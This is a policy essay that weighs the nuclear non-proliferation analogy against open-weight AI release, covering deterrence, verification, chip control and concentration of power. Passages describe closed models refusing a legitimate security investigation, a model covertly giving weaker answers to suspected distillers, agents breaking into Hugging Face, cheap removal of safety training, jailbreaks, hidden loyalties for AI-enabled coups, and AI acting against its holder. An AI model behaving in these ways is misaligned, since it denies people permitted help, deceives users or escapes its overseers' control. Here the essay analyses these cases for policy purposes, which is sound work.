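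Risk may also depend more on rivalries than on the number of states. Five states form 10 pairs and nine form 36, but most of those pairs have no reason to fight. France's bomb created few new nuclear rivalries, while Pakistan's created the most violent one so far. The calculation also leaves out the size of each arsenal. Russia and the United States own most of the warheads, so the chance of the worst war depends much more on those two than on the number of nuclear states.

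None of the statistical studies shows a 44 per cent drop in the risk of nuclear use, though they don't rule one out, especially for states that would otherwise have fought large conventional wars. Anyone who claims that nine nuclear states are as safe as five needs a reason to believe in a drop of about that size, and the evidence of greater caution is too weak to provide one.

### Why eight decades without nuclear use prove little

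Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The nine current nuclear states have had the bomb for a combined total of about 520 years. If each state had carried a 1 per cent risk of using it each year, the chance of no use in that time would have been about 0.5 per cent, so the true risk was probably lower. But the chance would have been 59 per cent with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and 95 per cent with a risk of 0.01 per cent. The record is little help in choosing between those two rates, yet over the next 50 years the chance that at least one of nine states uses a nuclear weapon would be 36 per cent at the higher rate and about 4 per cent at the lower.

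It is also unclear why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Narang and Sagan discuss four explanations: fear of retaliation, the lack of any crisis with high enough stakes, a moral taboo, and the small number of nuclear states. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not easily explain why nuclear states held back against enemies without the bomb. If the small number of nuclear states was the reason, adding more would make nuclear use more likely. Narang and Sagan think newer nuclear states have avoided escalation largely through luck.

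Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a good reason for caution in policy but a poor test of the two theories. Waltz accepted that somebody might use a nuclear weapon one day, and a single use would support Sagan's case against proliferation only if it came from a danger that proliferation had increased. An accident in the American arsenal, for instance, might have happened no matter how many other states had the bomb.

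### When deterrence does not work

Deterrence works only against an attacker that others can identify, that has something to lose, and that controls its own weapons. Waltz thought that states met these conditions. In his view, rulers want a country left to rule, and a government that set off a bomb anonymously could not be sure of staying anonymous. He suggested that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful about what it said, in case another country blamed it for somebody else's attack. The risk of being wrongly blamed might make Libya more cautious, but it also means that retaliation could hit the wrong country.

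The threat of retaliation may not deter a terrorist group, which may have no territory to threaten and whose members may be willing to die. Waltz noted that everyone seemed to think terrorists could hide a bomb, and asked why states couldn't do the same. But if bombs are that easy to hide, the concealment that protects a small state's arsenal would also help such a group.

The main defence against such a group is to keep it from getting fissile material. Terrorists have no enrichment plants or reactors, so they would have to steal or buy material that a state had made. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, this became a leading fear in the United States. Harvard Kennedy School credits Matthew Bunn, a former White House official, with conceiving an American programme to secure poorly guarded material in many countries. Every additional stock, including a civil stock in a country that has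 never wanted a bomb, is another place to steal from.

Threats of retaliation can't prevent a technical accident, and they may not restrain a dictator who expects to be overthrown and killed anyway. Deterrence has applied as broadly as it has partly because building a bomb takes a state's resources, and states have cities and governments to lose. It would apply much less broadly if small groups could make similarly powerful weapons by themselves.

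## How far does the nuclear record apply to AI?

Frontier AI models and nuclear weapons both take enormous resources to build, but a model is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI, like nuclear technology, could have catastrophic and irreversible consequences, but that its physics are different and it spreads much faster.

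Many researchers draw on the nuclear record anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and found that much of their value doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. For example, nuclear history provides a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and the Baruch Plan is a precedent for discussing radical ideas. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the review covered only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it was likely to find uses for that history. And the argument that AI will spread safely because civil reactors mostly did still depends on the two technologies being alike in the ways that affect whether they spread safely.

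| Feature | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI | Case for diffusion, compared with nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits its spread | Plants that make fissile material | Chips for training, but the finished model is a copyable file | Stronger on power, weaker on catastrophe |
| Recall after transfer | Suppliers can stop fuel and parts | Developers cannot recall downloaded weights | Weaker |
| Line between civil and dangerous use | Blurred but measurable | No agreed line | Stronger for access, weaker for safe sharing |
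| Main developers | Governments | Companies | Unclear |
| Verification | Inspectors can measure material | Inspectors could count chips, but not watch every copy of a model | Weaker |
| Defensive value of wide use | Little beyond deterrence | Models can find software flaws for owners to repair | Stronger |
| Value of extra capability | Levels off | No known plateau | Weaker |
| Acting against its holder | Not possible | Possible | Weaker |

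### Scarce plants and copyable files

The best-known criticism of the comparison is that AI has no scarce ingredient equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But AI Frontiers expects Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and smugglers already evade the export rules. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

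This argument exaggerates how scarce the nuclear inputs were. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and suppliers could control only the plants that enriched it. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network showed that even this control was imperfect. But controls that smugglers can evade can still cause delay, and AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls do.

The difference is much greater once a model exists. A country with one centrifuge still has to build a second, but anyone who downloads a model can copy it at almost no cost. Gomes writes that open models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. Gomes concludes that governments should concentrate on the hardware that runs AI models.

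The encryption comparison explains why nobody can recall a released model, but it is less convincing as an argument that withholding one is pointless. A skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but training a frontier model takes a data centre. A developer that keeps its weights secure therefore delays others, at least until a rival trains and releases something comparable.

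Easy copying can make power less concentrated by bringing a capability to people who could never have afforded a reactor. It also raises the risk of catastrophe, because the capability reaches people whom no threat of retaliation would deter.

### No weapons-grade model

Civil nuclear sharing was safest when suppliers could provide the useful part of the technology and keep back the dangerous part. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that this is impossible with AI, because a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The paper overstates the contrast when it says that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since Japan does it to recover reactor fuel. Still, an inspector can test a uranium sample to find out whether it is closer to reactor fuel or to bomb material, while no test of a model's weights gives a comparable measurement.

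*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a blogger on AI, identifies AI's lack of an equivalent to "weapons-grade" material as one obstacle to repeating Eisenhower's bargain of access in return for restraint. It suggests "if-then commitments", under which developers continue unless tests detect a dangerous capability that everyone agreed on beforehand. It recommends these over relying on chip restrictions, which it warns could deepen political divisions and provoke an arms race. The commitments would give AI a threshold that physics doesn't provide. However, tests can miss some of a model's capabilities, and competing companies and governments would have to agree on where to set the threshold.

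AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Most countries have managed without reactors, but they would probably find it much harder to manage without AI. This range of uses is a good reason to give people access, even though it makes safe access harder to arrange.

### What inspectors could check

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the detectors used to verify the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors used these detectors to distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside an AI model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Zaidi and Dafoe add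 that a government can detect another country's nuclear tests and missile deployments without its cooperation, which is harder with AI.

Others are more hopeful. A 2023 study by Baker, cited in Hatz's review, concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that companies document every transfer of chip components and that inspectors monitor the factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds ways to locate and monitor chips already in use. Hidden chips would still be harder to find than hidden uranium because they aren't radioactive.

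These methods would help check who is training a large model, but they would show very little about what someone does with a model after downloading it. The safest civil nuclear exports were reactors that inspectors could visit. The difficulty of inspecting users therefore weakens the case for open release much more than it weakens the case for a treaty among a few developers.

People who admire the IAEA disagree about whether its success would carry over to AI. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, think it would, because computing also needs machines, space and energy. They think the main lesson is to build an independent agency with technical expertise. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA's inspections "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, but rejects the model for AI. Backovsky and Bryson are right about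 data centres, which are large and stay in one place, but their argument doesn't help much with a model file on a private computer.

Politics may matter as much as technology. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan just after the Second World War and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI may give no such visible warning before governments have to act. But they also thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another, and had less directly opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. Their view of those interests looks less secure now that American officials are threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions.

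### Companies and defenders

Governments funded and controlled early nuclear work, but companies lead in AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to a count cited by Klyman and Piliero. A company with a monopoly would answer to its owners instead of to voters, which is a reason to spread its technology. But a government can regulate a company, whereas in 1945 the only holder of the bomb was a government. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes fights between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon and White House over how the government should use AI. Private ownership may divide power between companies and the government as long as neither can overrule the other.

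Wide use of AI can also help defenders in a way that nuclear weapons can't, because the owner of a program can use AI to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the head of Nvidia, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not release the model publicly, and Patel described a plan to let American companies use it first to repair their systems. Huang replied that defenders also need open models, so that researchers everywhere can build protective systems.

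Huang's company sells the chips that open models run on, but the point about defence is reasonable. It strengthens the case for wide access, though not necessarily for open weights, because Patel's example works only if defenders get the model before attackers do. A company hosting the model can give it to defenders first, while an open release reaches both groups at once.

### More capability and less control

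Kenneth Waltz's case for the spread of nuclear weapons depended on a small arsenal being enough to deter a country with a large one. Zaidi and Dafoe, by contrast, see no obvious point at which extra AI capability stops bringing an advantage. AI Frontiers similarly argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas an AI system's usefulness depends on how well it performs. A country with last year's model may therefore be unable to counter one with this year's.

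Open release can therefore even out power only if the released model is close to the best, and models that good are also the most likely to be dangerous. However, the lack of a plateau gives more reason to worry about a single leader. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its first developer a lasting advantage, but calls the idea unproven.

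Some strategists hope to deter such a leader without spreading the technology. Hatz's review describes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would threaten to attack the infrastructure of anyone who tried to dominate through AI. Like an air raid on a reactor, such an attack requires a target, so it might work against a data centre but could not destroy every copy of a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

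AI might also act against its holder, whereas reactors and bombs can fail but don't adapt to the people trying to control them. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage because AI systems are complex and adaptive, though they say these dangers can seem fantastic or depend on theory. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) reports that participants at a workshop it held likewise called the risks of AI uncertain and those of nuclear weapons comparatively well understood.

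If loss of control is a real danger, every new holder adds a place where it could happen. Threatening holders with retaliation would do little to prevent an attack by an AI they no longer controlled, because they would not have chosen to attack. A monopoly would not remove the danger, since a single developer could still lose control of the most capable model.

### Which parts match?

Patel suggested to Huang that computing power is like enriched uranium, because it has good and bad uses and the United States would not want to send it to some countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said the same could be said of electricity. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, Huang objected that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and nobody recommends atomic bombs to their family.

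Chips are a poor match for uranium, because a bomb uses up its uranium while chips remain after producing a model. Klyman and Piliero's comparison of chips with centrifuges is better, and it makes a data centre the counterpart of an enrichment plant. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* draws a similar parallel between AI export controls and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The match is still loose, because ordinary people own graphics chips for playing games.

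A model's weights correspond to what the plant produces. Like reactor fuel, they have many peaceful uses. But reactor fuel needs further processing in centrifuges before it can go into a bomb, while a model may need very little processing before it can be misused. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undid the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples for less than $0.20. Removing a model's refusals gives it no new abilities, so this matters only if the model could already do something dangerous, in which case the weights are close to a finished product.

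A supplier of hosted AI keeps the model and gives customers only its output, much as a power station keeps its plant and supplies electricity. Unlike electricity from a reactor, though, AI output can help a customer build its own version of the technology. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios reports that in July 2026 the White House's top science official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of using Anthropic's technology this way to build its Kimi model.

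Hosting a model doesn't guarantee safety either. In the experiment, the researchers altered a closed OpenAI model through a service that OpenAI sold to customers. The same attack worked on an open model from Meta, but only OpenAI could withdraw access to its model.

Under Atoms for Peace, the United States shared research, reactors and fuel but kept its weapons and enrichment plants. A similar AI programme might publish some research and offer conditional access to hosted models. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes something like this, with the United States and its allies regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI and together restricting chip supplies to countries that stayed out.

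Recipients of an open-weight release don't need the developer afterward, so the release is closer to handing over the product than to Atoms for Peace. The most reassuring part of the civil nuclear record comes from power reactors that ran on imported fuel under inspection. It is better evidence about hosted access than about open weights.

### Is an open model really a finished product?

The best objection to this conclusion is that running a model always takes chips, whereas a finished bomb no longer needs the centrifuges that enriched its uranium. Patel argues that a hacker running a million copies of a model is much more dangerous than one running a thousand. If so, an open model is more like a reactor delivered without fuel than a bomb, because whoever controls the chips still controls much of what people can do with the model.

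The objection is right that scale matters. Two countries with the same free model are not equally powerful if one can run far more copies of it. How much a lack of chips would limit an attacker trying to cause a catastrophe depends on how many copies the attack requires. Breaking into thousands of networks at once might take a great many copies, but getting help with a single weapon might take only one, running slowly.

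The hardware barrier also weakens over time. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. People can now run smaller open models on ordinary computers. The largest new models still need expensive equipment, so the barrier is most effective in the first months after a model's release.

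The closest match to an open model in the nuclear record may be India's CIRUS reactor, which Canada could not stop by cutting off the fuel. Similarly, a developer cannot stop people who already have suitable chips from running an open model. But India had to build another reactor to get more plutonium than CIRUS could make, whereas anyone with an open model can copy it at once. Open release therefore gives up more control than the loosest civil nuclear agreements did, even though users still need chips.

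AI Frontiers would also object that AI is not a weapon, which is a fair reason not to treat every open model like a bomb. A developer that hands over a finished product gives up control of it, but this does little harm if the product is harmless. The nuclear comparison can help a developer see how much control it would lose by releasing a model's weights, but judging how dangerous that loss would be requires evidence about that model.

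## Does releasing AI models openly spread power?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide who uses it. How far this spreads power depends on what else people need to use the model well and on how much better the developer's unpublished models are.

The most prominent argument for open release in 2026 came from the chip industry. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and groups signed it at first, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains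 from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Fortune (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

### How open weights could disperse power

The clearest advantage of open weights is that nobody can take them back. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how people lost access to a closed model in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, and the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic found the rule so hard to follow that it withdrew both models from everyone. A country that loses its nuclear fuel supplier usually has a year or more to find another, but these customers lost access as soon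 as Anthropic withdrew the models. The Stimson Center expects such episodes to push other countries towards Chinese AI.

The host of a closed model can also refuse particular requests. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores open models for download. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), the leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

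Open weights also help competitors. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* estimates that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Most companies could never do that, but they can adapt an open model. Several hosts can also offer the same open model, so customers can switch hosts and keep using it. The Stimson Center adds that countries outside the West can cheaply adapt open models to their own needs. But a company that builds on an open model does not learn how to train the next one, so it still depends on a developer to keep releasing models.

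People can run an open model privately. In a *Journal of Democracy* essay, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. Running a model on her own laptop keeps her questions private. It also doesn't require a credit card from a trusted bank, as closed models usually do. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped dozens of activists use AI assistants, so he has seen some of this first-hand.

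He concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. A dissident's government can also download the same model, and it has far more computers. Open weights shift power towards her only if privacy is worth more to her than the extra capability is to the police. That is plausible for planning a protest, since the police could already read her messages and she had no comparable help.

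Finally, outsiders can inspect an open model. Closed developers design and grade their own safety tests, and most independent researchers can't repeat those tests on the weights. When a developer publishes the weights, researchers can check its claims about that model, but they learn little about how the developer uses any stronger model it has kept private.

### Commercial interests on both sides

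Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power (*MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Many of the companies that make this argument would also profit from open models. Lambert explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that if AI belonged to a few giant customers, they would design their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits. So Nvidia has good reason to want many model developers, but no similar reason to want many chip makers.

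Lambert, who supports open models, wrote this after Huang resigned, and he expected much of Nvidia's funding for open models to end. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). American open models evidently depended heavily on one executive at one company.

Closed developers have the opposite interest. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list of signatories and would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That was an oversimplification, because Microsoft's cloud service was one of the places where approved customers could use Mythos.

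OpenAI and Google signed within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as left alone to defend a business model that all three companies still rely on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he was protecting that business and said he had never sought a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic asks for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, limits on chip sales to authoritarian states, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation of other companies' models. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that this amounts to banning everything that makes open models good. That is an overstatement, since a safety test is not a ban, but a crackdown on distillation would slow some of Anthropic's rivals.

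Scott (2026) objects to both camps in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. The objection is partly fair because when Meta or Nvidia publishes a model, the public gets the weights, but the company chose which model to publish and can choose differently next time.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public, because it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important systems. The eleven, all American, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic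 offered up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic gave no access to the general public, or to any company, university or government agency it had not chosen. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind.

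Opinions of the restriction differed from the start. On the day it was announced, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) that it "sounds necessary to me". The Stimson Center accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but warned against making it a lasting policy. A few companies would then decide who can use advanced AI and which questions it will answer, and a less scrupulous company could follow the precedent. The Center would rather focus on repairing software faster, since it expects an open model to match Mythos within a year.

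The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's authority concerned a related decision. When Fable 5 came out, it gave weaker answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models, without telling them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the open-weights letter, wrote that the problem was less that the decision was bad than that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible two days after the release. Konwinski's point applies even more strongly to the choice of who got access to Mythos Preview, which he was not discussing, because that choice determined whose software got repaired first.

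Anthropic has published reasons that partly address this. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to stop people misusing such a model. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders needed a head start. It suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to do the work. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to eligible security professionals, but it still ran the scheme itself.

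The restriction gave Anthropic power beyond choosing its partners. In April the company knew of many serious software flaws that nobody had yet repaired, and it withheld the details until the software's owners could fix them. A company with worse intentions could have exploited those flaws. Publishing the weights would have ended this advantage, but only by making the model available to criminals and hostile governments as well. An independent body could have kept the same restriction without leaving one company in charge, so the case against letting Anthropic decide who gets access is stronger than the case against restricting access at all.

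Like NATO allies that host American bombs, the partners had access to the models but did not control them. The export order in June then showed that Anthropic did not fully control its models either.

### Computing power is still concentrated

People who download the same model do not become equally powerful, because some have more chips to run it on than others. For example, a data centre with ten times the computing capacity of another could run ten times as many copies of the model, if both ran it equally efficiently.

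Lambert reports that start-ups hosting open models also struggle to get enough chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity. Few hosts can expand, so they face little pressure to lower prices, and an open model can be expensive to use even though it is free to copy. He expects closed developers to win as long as the shortage lasts, because they can spread their costs over more customers and design their models and data centres together.

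*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds meaningful concentration among the companies that supply chips and data centres, as well as among those that make models. It warns that a single dominant provider might become too big for the government to let fail, and so harder to control. Open weights do little about concentration in chips and data centres. They may even strengthen the companies that own the hardware, because a model anyone can copy is worth less, while the chips to run it are still scarce.

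The shortage matters less to a journalist or an activist, who may need only one copy of a model. Open weights seem better at protecting people from a powerful company or government than at helping them compete with it.

### Do three companies control the market?

Three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of American enterprises' use of AI models through an API, the connection over which one company's software sends requests to another's, according to an article the World Economic Forum published in September 2026. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works at Reflection, an open-model company that would benefit from concern about this concentration.

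Kostanyan attributes the figure to a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo's interest is the opposite of his, since a large share for the leading closed developers makes its investment look good. The figure suits both of them, so it needs support from a source with no stake in it.

The figure also leaves out consumers, governments and other countries, and it predates Kimi K3. A company that runs an open model on its own computers may send no requests to an outside provider, so an API measure can miss it. Lambert thinks the most valuable uses of open models are on private systems like these, where researchers can't easily count them. The three companies' share of all business use is therefore probably lower than 88 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

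Even a generous correction would leave a concentrated market. Open models had been available for years when Menlo made its estimate, yet most of the customers it measured still paid for closed ones. In October 2026, the top eight models in an independent ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis were all closed. Customers can switch to an open model if a provider raises its prices, but so far few American enterprises seem to have needed to. A market with three competing providers is also much less dangerous than a market with only one.

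### A few Chinese firms supply the best open models

The leading open-weight models in mid-2026 were mostly Chinese. In November Lambert called Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, the best Western open model in a while, but said it was far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI. More money might not close the gap. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that Moonshot's researchers are probably just as skilled.

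These models spread power between countries because they give the rest of the world an alternative to American companies. But that alternative depends on a handful of firms that could stop publishing their models whenever it suited them or the Chinese government told them to. Meta already publishes some of its models and keeps others closed, and a Chinese firm that took the lead would have the same commercial reason to keep some of its models closed.

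If the Chinese firms stopped releasing open models, everyone could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind with each new closed model. Old weights would not protect their owners against a rival with a much better model, whereas an old nuclear arsenal can still deter a rival with much better weapons.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Comparisons between open and closed models usually cover only public models, but companies' strongest models may be well ahead of these. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. An Anthropic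 mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years.

Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases.

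If the companies kept their best models to themselves, open models would trail those models by more than the few months by which they trail the best public ones, and outsiders could not measure the gap. Paying customers would fall behind too. CNAS warns that internal use makes a company's activities less transparent and creates risks that governments find hard to manage. Holding back a dangerous model may be the right decision for safety, but it gives a few dozen or a few hundred people abilities that nobody else has.

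### Could open models stop a small group from seizing power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most extreme danger of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required many people, such as soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and coups often fail when those people refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check, so a very small group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy.

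The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the armed forces later use. Or a few insiders could have exclusive use of AI that far exceeds human ability in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and build up their power until nobody could stop them.

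The United States gained only limited influence from its nuclear monopoly, but that offers little reassurance about AI. AI that could staff a police force or a ministry would help its owners govern, which nuclear weapons can't do. The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and on institutions giving it a great deal of authority, and no one has used AI this way to carry out a coup.

Open models would help most against exclusive access, because they would eventually give other people similar abilities. But they might come too late, since Anthropic expected its lead in hacking to last 6 to 12 months and a coup can be over in days. If AI speeds up AI research, the same delay would also mean a wider gap in ability. Even if everyone had the same model, the insiders would probably have far more chips, so they could run many more copies than their opponents.

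Open weights would help less against the other two routes. A citizen with a good model on a laptop can't stop an army of loyal machines. A government could examine an open model before using it, but researchers don't yet understand models well enough to be sure of finding any hidden loyalties.

An older open model could still help people resist a coup. Plotters who controlled the main AI companies could cut off their opponents' access, as the export order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers. Journalists, judges and loyal officers with their own copies could keep using AI to secure their computers, check official claims and organise resistance. This would seriously hinder a group with a small lead, though probably not one with a decisive lead. Open weights might also help new plotters, especially in countries with weak institutions, where a modest advantage could be enough.

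Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies share their frontier systems with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Neither step requires a company to publish its weights. An open release comes too late to prevent months of exclusive use of the strongest models. Sharing those models earlier would address this problem, provided that the plotters could not revoke everyone else's access.

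## Does releasing AI models openly make catastrophe more likely?

Criminals and terrorists can download the same open model that might help journalists and judges resist a coup. How much danger this adds depends on what the criminals and terrorists could already do. According to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should measure an open model's risk against its substitutes. A substitute might be a search engine, a hired expert, a stolen copy of a closed model or an open model released a month earlier.

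Suppose a gang can break into 10 companies a year with the tools it has, and into 12 with a newly released model. The marginal risk of the release is the two extra break-ins. This measure can understate the combined risk of several releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Five releases that each add two break-ins would double the gang's yearly total from 10 to 20, yet each developer could truthfully show that its own model added little.

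Most of the evidence about open models concerns hacking, and most hacking is not catastrophic. A stolen customer database costs a company money, whereas cutting off a region's power and water for weeks could kill many people. A rise in ordinary cybercrime after a release would show that the model helps attackers, but would be weaker evidence that it makes catastrophe more likely.

### How far open models trail closed ones

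Closed models have so far reached each level of hacking ability first, which gives defenders with access to them time to repair their software before open models catch up. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

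AISI gave models 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst could do and some of which require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also tested whether models could break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines through a chain of 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
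| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, better than it fits DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was not the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also had no staff or software defending them, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

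The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, separately reached a similar estimate. It judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, again a gap of four months, although GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of a model released six months earlier. In a later test, CAISI found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

The open models were cheaper too. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

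AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Within weeks, Z.ai's next model came close to matching it.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

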